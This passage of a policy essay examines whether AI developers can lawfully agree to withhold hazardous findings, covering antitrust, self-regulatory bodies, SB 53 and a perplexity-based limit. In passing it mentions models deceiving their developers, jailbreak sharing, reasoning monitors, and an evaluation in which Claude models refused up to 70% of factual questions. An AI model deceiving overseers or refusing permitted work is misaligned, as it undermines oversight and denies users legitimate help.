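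The change also reduced trust in Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many informed outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and asked why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic couldn't. Williams and Freund reacted negatively at first but became more sympathetic. They thought it was better for the company to admit its constraints than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't follow in practice, though they worried that competitors would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

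Anthropic still paused voluntarily after dropping the pledge. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to do so whenever it saw fit. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that on 30 November the company delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop new protections, and that Amodei said the delay could be longer. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause applied to general release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have welcomed the caution, or taken it as a sign that the model was unusually powerful.

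Staying silent sets a company back much less than pausing does, so a promise of silence is probably less fragile than the fate of Anthropic's pledge suggests. Still, the pledge shows that a company can revise its own policy when competition makes a promise look too burdensome, even if nobody has yet taken advantage of its restraint. The November delay is more encouraging about voluntary caution, but Anthropic announced it publicly and got credit for it, which a company that quietly withholds a hazardous finding does not.

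## Whether competition law lets rivals agree to stay silent

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge. Companies that wanted a more lasting commitment to withhold findings could sign a contract with each other, but in the United States that contract would have to comply with antitrust law. No court appears to have ruled on an agreement to keep hazardous findings private, and lawyers who write about AI have paid much more attention to agreements to slow development. Anyone assessing whether a secrecy agreement is legal therefore has to rely partly on cases from other industries.

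### The Sherman Act's two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would cover most business contracts, since a contract usually restrains someone. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the Supreme Court has long applied the ban only to unreasonable restraints. A violation requires both an agreement and an unreasonable restraint on competition, so a company that decides alone to publish nothing can't break section 1.

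Courts condemn some types of agreement as illegal *per se*, without considering the reasons for them. Agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up customers or limit production usually fall under this rule. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, asking whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. They sometimes take a shorter "quick look" if anyone with a basic grasp of economics could see that an agreement hurts customers.

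The legal test a court applies often decides the case. Felstead gives the example of AI companies that agree not to undercut each other's prices so that they can all afford safety research. A court could condemn that agreement without asking whether the research was any good. If the same companies tested their models together, a court would look at how the testing affected customers and competition, and the companies would have a good chance of winning.

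Even under the rule of reason, public safety may not count as a benefit. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineering association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) recounts that the Supreme Court called this defense "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead thinks a court might be more receptive to a defense based on catastrophic AI risks, which fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the companies. But companies defending a secrecy pact would be wise to argue that it improves products as well as safety.

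The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the Act, but only the Justice Department can bring criminal cases. Reassurance from a federal agency removes only part of the risk, because state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can also sue, and a company that loses a private case may owe three times the damage it caused.

### Swapping threat data

Competitors face the least antitrust risk when they exchange technical information about attacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. According to an October 2026 legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement covers information such as the technical signatures of attacks and ways to defend against them, but not prices, output, costs or strategic plans. AI companies' exchanges about model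 vulnerabilities, malicious users and incidents can resemble this kind of sharing, according to the same analysis.

The 2014 statement only describes how the agencies would use their powers. Congress went further in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, under which private companies do not violate antitrust law by exchanging "a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure" for cybersecurity purposes. This exemption also protects them from private antitrust lawsuits, which an agency's statement can't do.

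The exemption covers only information that helps protect computer systems or the data on them, so it suits only some hazardous findings. A jailbreak that turns a model into a hacking tool arguably qualifies, but a finding that a model can help someone grow a pathogen almost certainly doesn't. The exemption protects companies that share information with each other, but its wording does not mention agreements to withhold that information from everyone else.

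Companies can't count on the Act remaining in force. It was originally due to expire in September 2025. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) reported that the Act lapsed briefly during the government shutdown that autumn and again early in 2026. President Trump signed another short extension on 2 September, according to National Law Review's *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority*. When DiMolfetta's *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (2026) covered the renewal campaign in November, the Act was still in force, but only until 11 December 2026.

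The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported that the Senate had not begun debating its own version, after a vote to start failed 50–46 in July. Senator Rand Paul, chair of the responsible committee, has also held up a long renewal over free speech concerns. A lapse wouldn't make threat sharing illegal, since companies could still rely on the rule of reason and the 2014 statement, but it would give cautious lawyers a reason to stop an exchange until Congress acted.

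Felstead wants Congress to copy the exemption for AI. In May 2025 the Law Reform Institute, a think tank, drafted a Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. The draft would let companies exchange information or assistance to prevent, investigate or reduce "a frontier model risk", whether or not computers were the target. The institute also proposed letting the Justice Department and the FTC ask a court to stop any anticompetitive exchange. The draft would clearly protect a private warning about biological weapons, but it is less clear whether agreeing not to publish the warning would count as "assistance".

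### Sharing capability results

A capability result can show rivals how advanced an unreleased model is, and perhaps roughly when it will go on sale. The Mondaq analysis treats discussions of model capabilities, release dates and training spending as closer to breaking competition law. Felstead warns that a company with access to a rival's unreleased model could work out commercially sensitive facts.

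He still expects courts to uphold most joint testing and incident sharing if anyone challenges them. A short report that a model crossed a danger threshold should be fairly safe if it leaves out the launch date and how the developer trained the model.

Companies that run tests together have some extra protection under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. If they sign a contract for joint research, a court must apply the rule of reason. They can also notify the government to limit any damages to the actual harm, rather than triple that amount. Felstead thinks jointly designed tests of model safeguards would probably qualify.

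The 1993 Act explicitly allows a joint venture to keep its work "protected and proprietary", so six developers that ran a biology trial together could probably keep the results to themselves. The Act would help them much less if they agreed to withhold findings that each had made alone, because it excludes most agreements that restrict the sharing of developments from outside the venture.

### Agreeing not to publish

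Suppose six developers promise each other never to publish answer keys for tests of dangerous biology. They keep selling the same models, and each still sets its own prices and launch dates. They would otherwise have given the answer keys away for free. This doesn't look much like a limit on output, so a court would probably apply the rule of reason, though no court has said so.

The closest precedent may be *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), in which a group of dentists had agreed not to send patients' X-rays to insurance companies that wanted them for checking claims. The Supreme Court declined to treat the agreement as illegal per se but still found it unlawful, because it denied customers information they wanted. The dentists argued that insurers might use the X-rays to make bad decisions about treatment, but the Court rejected this for much the same reason it had rejected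 the engineers' argument.

The case suggests that a secrecy agreement is most at risk when it hides information that buyers want. A hospital choosing between two models would want to know if one is easy to jailbreak, so an agreement among all the leading developers to conceal such results looks similar to the agreement to withhold X-rays. The hospital doesn't need the answer key to a test of a model's weapons knowledge, so agreeing to withhold that is probably less risky. Companies could also reduce the risk by agreeing to withhold only the method behind a jailbreak, leaving each firm free to publish how often its safeguards fail.

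Training insights would be the worst subject for an agreement to stay silent. Smaller developers learn from published methods, so if six leading developers agreed to stop publishing theirs, they would cut off their own future competition. They would also take a legal risk for almost no benefit, since each already keeps its best methods secret.

### Delaying a model

In coordinated pausing, developers stop work on similar models after one model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Felstead examined the four versions of this scheme. An agreement to delay a model carries the most legal risk of the four, because the companies would be agreeing when to sell their products.

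In the voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure. This raises little concern because there is no agreement, and courts don't treat rivals as conspirators just because they behave alike. In the contract version, developers commit to each other to pause. Felstead sees considerable risk that a court would call this an output restriction and condemn it per se.

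The third version uses a *mutual auditor*, an outside evaluator that several rivals each authorise to test their models and notify the others. The developers sign contracts with the auditor rather than with one another. But one firm's failed test would still halt another firm's work, so a court might see the arrangement as a joint restriction. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies an arguable case for the rule of reason. Courts have allowed sports teams to agree on the rules of a game, for instance, because without rules they would have no matches to sell.

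In the last version a law requires the pause. Companies that obey a legal requirement aren't conspiring, so the antitrust problem disappears.

Voluntary commitments work better for silence than for pausing, because a company loses much less by staying silent alone than by pausing alone. One developer could publish a policy of never releasing answer keys, and others could copy it. A policy of staying silent only if five named rivals do the same is legally riskier, since it resembles an offer waiting for acceptance. Unfortunately, conditional promises would also do the most to reassure a nervous rival.

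In its charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Felstead says that OpenAI could decide alone to stop competing, but assisting presumably needs the rival's consent. Once the two companies settled the details, they might have an unlawful agreement to restrict output.

| Agreement | Likely test | Risk | Basis |
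|---|---|---|---|
| Swapping threat data | Rule of reason, or exempt if the 2015 Act applies | Low | The 2014 statement and the Act for cyber threats; Mondaq for the comparison with AI |
| Sharing capability results | Rule of reason | Low to moderate, and higher if they reveal launch plans | Felstead and Mondaq on similar exchanges; the risk levels are an inference |
| Not publishing a class of finding | Probably the rule of reason | Low for answer keys, higher for facts that buyers want | Inference from cases in other industries |
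| Delaying a model | Possibly illegal per se | High | Felstead and Holland & Knight |

### The waiver dispute

The question became political on 12 September 2026, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. He wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A footnote, which Holland & Knight quotes, mentions "waivers of antitrust restrictions". Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, described this as a request for permission to discuss joint limits on pace, and noted that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on it within hours.

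Amodei was therefore asking for help with the riskiest kind of agreement. The dispute that followed was about slowing development, and it did very little to settle whether rivals can legally agree to withhold hazardous findings.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, objected three days later. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he told an audience in Washington, meaning that the companies wanted barriers to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both. His opinion mattered more than most because, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), he had opened an investigation into several AI companies and was vice chair of the White House task force considering how existing laws apply to them.

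Two antitrust officials from the previous administration also saw no need for an exemption, though for different reasons. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor as FTC chair, argued that existing law lets the government deal with dangerous products, according to the Mondaq analysis. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety.

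Kanter's point is more useful to AI companies, and it is probably right about sharing jailbreaks. But it does not assure them that a joint limit on pace would be legal, and he did not think they needed such a limit.

The Justice Department was more open to guidance. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust work, said on 17 September that the administration was considering whether to update the cybersecurity guidance to cover AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. Two days earlier, OpenAI's policy chief had said that his company had been discussing AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by 7 October companies had approached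 both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption.

No new guidance on AI safety appears to have followed. Companies also lack general guidance, because the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. *The "Safety" Cartel* (aicentral, July 2026) reported that an inquiry into replacing them had closed to comments in May but had not produced a new version. The old guidelines would have helped the leading developers only a little anyway. They presumed a collaboration lawful if its members had no more than 20% of the market, or if at least three independent research efforts could compete with theirs.

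A company can also ask the Justice Department for a *business review* of a specific plan. The department can answer that it doesn't currently intend to sue or that it will sue, or it can decline to say. Even a favourable answer doesn't stop it from suing later. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more worried than before.

No such letter for AI safety coordination seems to be public. *AI & Antitrust* (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 17 November 2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption, but several still wanted guidance or a review letter. One warned that industries have often set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if agencies could accept less competition in exchange for safety, they would soon be asked to weigh many other social goals.

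A review letter seems well suited to a narrow secrecy pact. Companies could describe a class of material, such as answer keys for weapons tests, without revealing any particular finding. They would also learn whether the department agrees that such a pact falls under the rule of reason.

By 30 November, Amodei's emphasis had moved towards legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. A legal duty would avoid the antitrust problem, as in Felstead's last version of pausing, but Congress would have to be willing to pass it.

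### Whether coordination protects the leaders

Many critics of the waiver cared more about who would benefit than about legal tests. Lawmakers and smaller technology companies feared that it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argued that new companies would struggle with burdens that rich, established ones could easily bear. Aicentral added that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it.

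This is a strong objection to agreements about pace, because companies that slow down together may keep their relative positions. It applies less to agreements to withhold weapons instructions, which no honest start-up needs to compete. But a start-up may need a withheld test set to find out whether its own model is dangerous. The leading companies could address this by giving vetted outsiders access to the test set.

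Private sharing can also put outsiders at a disadvantage. If six members of the Frontier Model Forum warn each other about a jailbreak, a developer outside the group may sell a model with a flaw that the six have repaired in theirs. Admitting more companies would make the exchange easier to defend in court, but each new member could leak the findings. A sensible compromise would be to send outsiders the warnings they need for repairs while limiting who sees the most hazardous details.

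### European law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition. It also covers decisions by associations of companies and *concerted practices*, in which rivals knowingly cooperate instead of competing independently. Exchanging sensitive information can be enough to fall under the ban. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior European Commission official, speaking about pricing software in March 2026, said that enforcers need not prove a formal agreement.

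European law distinguishes between agreements whose object, or basic purpose, is to restrict competition and those that restrict it only through their effects. This roughly resembles the American split between the two tests. Unlike a per se rule, Article 101 lets companies defend either kind of agreement by showing that it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place.

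AI companies should find it much easier to justify exchanging jailbreaks than launch plans. A secrecy rule adopted by an industry body could count as a decision by an association, even if no member signed a separate contract. These applications to AI are also inferences. American guidance would not protect a company in Europe.

### The trouble with penalties

A contractual fine could solve the prisoner's dilemma that makes silence unstable. In the earlier example, a company gains 2 by publishing if its rival stays silent and 1 if the rival publishes too. A fine slightly above 2 would make silence the better choice in both cases, even if the companies never expected to deal with each other again. For an unusually valuable finding worth 21 to its publisher, the fine would have to exceed 18. If a company instead gains 2 by privately misusing a finding, and rivals catch this one time in ten,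 the fine would have to exceed 20.

Felstead explains why such a clause would alarm a lawyer. Firm commitments, duties to notify, verification and consequences for defection make a pause effective, but they also prove that the companies have an agreement and show its terms. A schedule of fines for publishing, for example, would be useful evidence for anyone who wanted to sue.

If the companies had announced their pact openly, nobody would need to prove that it existed. The fines for breaking it could also count against them, because such fines suggest that some members would otherwise have published. A company that broke the pact could refuse to pay, arguing that the contract was illegal. If a court agreed, the members that kept the pact could not collect the fine and might be sued for damages themselves.

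Expelling a member instead of fining it is also risky, because the expelled company could accuse its rivals of a boycott. Its claim would be stronger if expulsion cut it off from warnings it needed to make its products safe.

A penalty for leaking another company's secret is much easier to defend than one that makes a company pay its competitors for publishing its own discovery. Companies routinely sign confidentiality agreements, and rivals would be unlikely to share a jailbreak if the recipient were free to post it online. A court would probably see the penalty for leaking as a necessary part of a useful exchange.

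## Substitutes for state enforcement

No general American law stops a company from publishing a hazardous finding about AI. Companies that want to rely on each other's silence therefore need some other way to notice a broken promise and make it costly. Their main options are:

| Device | Who detects a breach | Who punishes it | Penalty | Whom it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with damages | The other parties | A court, if one of them sues | Compensation for their losses | Companies that never signed, and anonymous leakers |
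| Exclusion from a sharing group | The other members | The group | Loss of future warnings | Outsiders, and a leader that learns little from the others |
| Mutual auditor | The auditor, at each company that authorises it | The other companies, once the auditor tells them | Loss of their cooperation | Companies that refuse the auditor |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside one company | Customers, investors or officials, if the evaluators speak up | Bad publicity | Companies that invite nobody in |
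| Self-regulatory body | The body's own inspectors | The body | Fines, suspension or expulsion | Non-members, unless a law makes them join |

### Damages, exclusion and inspection

A company can sue a rival that breaks a contract, but courts award damages to compensate for the plaintiff's own losses. If a developer publishes the answer key to a test of dangerous virology, people who never signed the contract bear nearly all the risk, and a rival may be unable to prove any loss. The companies could instead write a large fixed payment into the contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce such a clause if the sum is far out of proportion to the likely loss. So even if competition law allowed a payment large enough to deter a company from publishing a spectacular result, the others might never collect it.

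A court can also order a company not to publish, but only if somebody asks in time. It would help if the companies promised to give each other notice, for example 30 days, before publishing anything in an agreed area. A failure to give notice would be easy to prove, and the other companies would have time to object.

A sharing group can exclude a member without going to court, but it has to know who leaked. To help trace leaks, it can give each member a slightly different copy of sensitive material. If six companies each receive a list of 500 jailbreaks with a few differences in wording, a copy posted on a forum can be traced to the company that received it. Marked text can also expose private misuse, since a model trained on it may complete a marked sentence word for word. In the earlier example of misuse, if marking raised the chance of getting caught from one in ten to one in two, the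 discount factor needed for honesty would fall from 0.91 to 0.67. Marking does not help catch a company that paraphrases the material or reproduces the result itself.

A mutual auditor could catch some of those cases by checking who at each company received the shared material and what they did with it. The auditor could not punish anyone, and the other companies would still have to decide whether to stop sharing. No developer has publicly given an auditor this job.

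Embedded evaluators are closer to existing practice. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company with "employee-like access", according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. The pledges concern assessing risk, and neither company asked its evaluators to enforce a promise to withhold findings. An evaluator who saw staff preparing to publish a hazardous finding could object privately, which might well work. Objecting publicly would be risky even if the contract allowed it, because attackers would learn what to look out for.

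### What gives FINRA its force

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit that polices American brokers. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to it. FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and can fine, suspend or expel them, and an expelled firm generally has to leave the business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, inspects FINRA, must approve most changes to its rules and can overturn its penalties.

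FINRA's power to fine depends on its power to expel. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect its fines. Members pay because they want to keep working as brokers, so someone who has already left the industry can ignore a fine.

Expulsion in turn depends on the government. In a 2024 case brought by the broker Alpine Securities, another appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision. The court thought the Constitution likely forbids a private body from using that much power without a government check.

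FINRA also regulates what its members publish. A senior employee must approve most advertising to ordinary investors, and new firms must file some of it with FINRA at least ten business days before using it. An AI regulator could similarly review papers on dangerous capabilities. But FINRA's rules exist to prevent misleading claims, while a secrecy rule would have to block accurate ones. A law forcing companies to accept such a rule would probably face a First Amendment challenge, because American courts are very reluctant to let the government stop publication in advance.

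### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US body modeled on FINRA. It would test the most powerful AI systems before their public release, and its funding would "likely mostly come from industry", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three companies were already in talks when Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*.

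Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted federal oversight of their planned standards authority. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report that this plan stalled when a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. By late September the companies planned to go ahead without the government and hoped to launch the authority by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

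The plan covers outside safety tests before a model is released, rules for reporting incidents, and qualifications for auditors. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported in *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) that the authority would turn companies' earlier voluntary promises into specific standards, and that the working group was still discussing whether the authority should run tests itself. The companies had reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser until June, about becoming its chief executive.

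Compared with FINRA, the plan has the standards but lacks most of what makes members obey them:

| Feature | FINRA | The planned authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Federal law requires it | No known legal requirement |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Not set out |
| Government oversight | The SEC | None |
| Effect of expulsion | A firm generally has to leave the business | A developer could keep selling its models |
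| Rules on publication | Advance approval of some advertising | None reported |

One aggregator reported that the authority formally launched in October 2026. Neither the three companies nor any major news outlet appears to have confirmed this, so it is safer to treat the authority as a plan. Accounts of its scope do not mention what developers may publish about hazardous findings. Its incident rules could still affect secrecy, since whoever receives the incident reports would know about several companies' most sensitive problems.

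The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested in July that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a FINRA-style regulator, and that its success would depend on design choices. Dropping federal oversight was probably the most important of those choices. Without a law behind it, the regulator can expel a developer only from its own membership.

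A self-regulator can sometimes work without compulsory membership. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced engineers to inspect plants and keeps its reports confidential. No law required companies to join, but every nuclear plant operator did, and the industry's mutual insurer considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums. The industry also had a federal regulator that could close a plant. The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. The operating company's top managers left only after the regulator shut the plant down in 1987 and the institute renewed its criticism.

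AI developers have no such common insurer, and no American regulator licenses them. Large customers could provide some enforcement by refusing to buy from developers outside the authority. This would pressure a company that sells to banks and hospitals, but would have little effect on one that gives its model weights away.

The authority also has to persuade companies that distrust its founders. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A developer with that view is unlikely to join the authority voluntarily or stay silent at its request.

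Congress could supply what is missing, but it would need a federal agency to fill a role like the SEC's. The obvious candidate is the government's AI testing centre, formerly called CAISI and now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and received $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The SEC spends roughly $2 billion. Former officials said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had also stopped publishing its research, and outsiders can't tell whether withholding it protects the public from hazardous details or the industry from bad news.

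### Cross-evaluation and the White House Accord

Rivals can build trust without a way to punish each other. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and each relaxed some safeguards for the other. They published the results that August. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with simulated misuse more readily than its own models did. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy.

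Each company gave a competitor the chance to embarrass it, and got useful criticism in return. This is a good start, although the stakes were low because anyone could already use the models involved. The companies could also cooperate this way while remaining quite suspicious of each other. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that it had broken the terms of use, though an OpenAI co-founder said the two events were unrelated.

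The exercise tested whether rivals could publish together, which is easier than jointly withholding a finding. One company could test withholding more directly by giving another a mildly sensitive result with an agreed publication date and seeing whether it stayed private until then. If it did, they could try something more sensitive. This would reveal little about how either company would behave with a very valuable finding, but it would expose careless handling before much was at risk.

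The White House Accord of September 2026 commits companies to even less. Its four commitments cover internal controls on models, an internal team to oversee them, an outside assessment, and a board committee to receive the reports. None concerns withholding a finding. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* pointed out that the 308-word document uses "should" throughout, names no auditors, and sets no deadlines or consequences. David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, called it "no substitute for hard law", according to Emirates 24/7's *AI founders cheer Trump’s calls for the industry to police itself*.

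According to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews*, Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, said that the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing. Those agencies can act only if a company has broken a law. The FTC can act against a company that deceives its customers, and breaking a public promise sometimes counts as deception. But the deception has to matter to customers, and hardly anyone chooses a chatbot because its maker promised never to publish hazardous material such as a virology answer key.

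The Accord says that the companies "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices", and the Center for AI Safety suggested that this could be its most important part if it eases antitrust worries. A rule against publishing answer keys would be a sensible topic for these meetings. The task force is reviewing ways for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, which would give officials more information but would not settle what the public is told.

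### Laws that require reports

California and the European Union already require some reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Normally every three months, large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

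A test that reveals a dangerous ability usually isn't an incident under this law, because the definition mostly requires actual harm. (One exception is a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.) The test result could still reach the state through the regular summaries. California exempts these summaries from its public records law, so a developer can report the result to the state without making it public.

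The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most powerful models send the European AI Office a detailed report on each model's risks before putting it on the market. They also report serious incidents, with deadlines ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms. A developer that refuses to sign must still report serious incidents under the Act.

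Neither SB 53 nor the EU code forbids companies from publishing hazardous findings. Both require companies to publish some information about risk, with exceptions. Under SB 53, a developer can redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. The EU code lets companies publish summaries that leave out commercially sensitive details and anything that would undermine their safeguards.

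A secrecy pact would have to comply with these rules. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so six companies could agree to withhold the details of a finding but not to deny that the risk exists. The Atomic Energy Act directly restricts information about the design of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, but no comparable American law covers biology or hacking in general.

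SB 53 could also make a company's own promise to withhold findings more credible. If a large developer wrote in its safety framework that it would never publish answer keys for weapons tests, California's attorney general could arguably seek up to $1 million for each violation. Anyone could detect the breach, and the company would not need a contract with its rivals. This is probably the closest existing thing to an enforceable promise to withhold findings, but it is weak because the fine is tiny for a company with billions in revenue, and a developer can rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

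### Pachocki's proposal

On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures that developers normally keep secret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the company's scores for how well its models predict text after *pretraining*, the long first stage of training on a huge body of data. Pachocki argues that this score has tracked new abilities better than benchmarks, which soon become too easy for new models.

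The measure is *log-perplexity*. A model reads a text it has not trained on and assigns a probability to each next token, which is a word or part of one. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, then:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

A lower score means better predictions. Converting the scores back into an average probability (the geometric mean, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms as the formula does) makes them easier to read:

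| Stage | Log-perplexity | Average probability given to the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and on what they must achieve before going past it. His example of such a requirement is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* noted that he set neither a first limit nor a date. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cited a Reuters report that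 the proposal also leaves open how to measure the milestone and who would verify it.

A breach would currently be difficult to detect. OpenAI measured its models on internal code that most rivals can't see, and scores would differ on other text. Microsoft could compare its models directly because it has OpenAI's test data and divides text into tokens the same way. It reported a score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that other companies might need a measure that doesn't depend on how they divide text.

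A company could also stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Pachocki acknowledges that the score leaves out improvements made after pretraining, including most of what models gain from reasoning before they answer. thezvi pointed out that, in the figures, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4 from almost three years earlier, though it could do far more. A cap on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

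Pachocki conceded that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company that wrongly believes its rival is far ahead may rush needlessly, and one that can see its rival's progress can make a conditional promise to slow down. The figures also reveal much less than a training insight would, because competitors can't learn from a score how to reach it.

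However, publishing the figures shows rivals what is possible. A developer with a score of 0.80 now knows that someone has reached 0.76 and that remarkable mathematics followed, which is a good reason to spend more. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), a mathematical model of an AI race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that the danger generally grew as teams learned more about each other's progress. The teams in the model cannot make agreements, so the result is a warning about publishing the figures with no limit attached, which is the current situation.

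The response so far is modest. Microsoft followed OpenAI, but the two are close partners, so this is weak evidence of how rivals will respond. Anthropic had not followed, and thezvi noted that securities rules restricted what it could say until 14 December because it had just gone public. He also quoted Nathan Calvin, who argued that OpenAI's release proves such numbers can't be very commercially sensitive. The release doesn't prove this, because a company with impressive-looking scores has much less to lose by publishing them than a company without.

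A mutual auditor could provide most of the assurance with less competition. Each developer would give its scores to the auditor, who would tell the others only whether everyone was below the agreed limit, so nobody would learn who was ahead. The auditor would also need access to models that companies never release, because a rival watching only public releases would not know whether an internal model had crossed the limit. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates at the two companies, and sources said that both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones.
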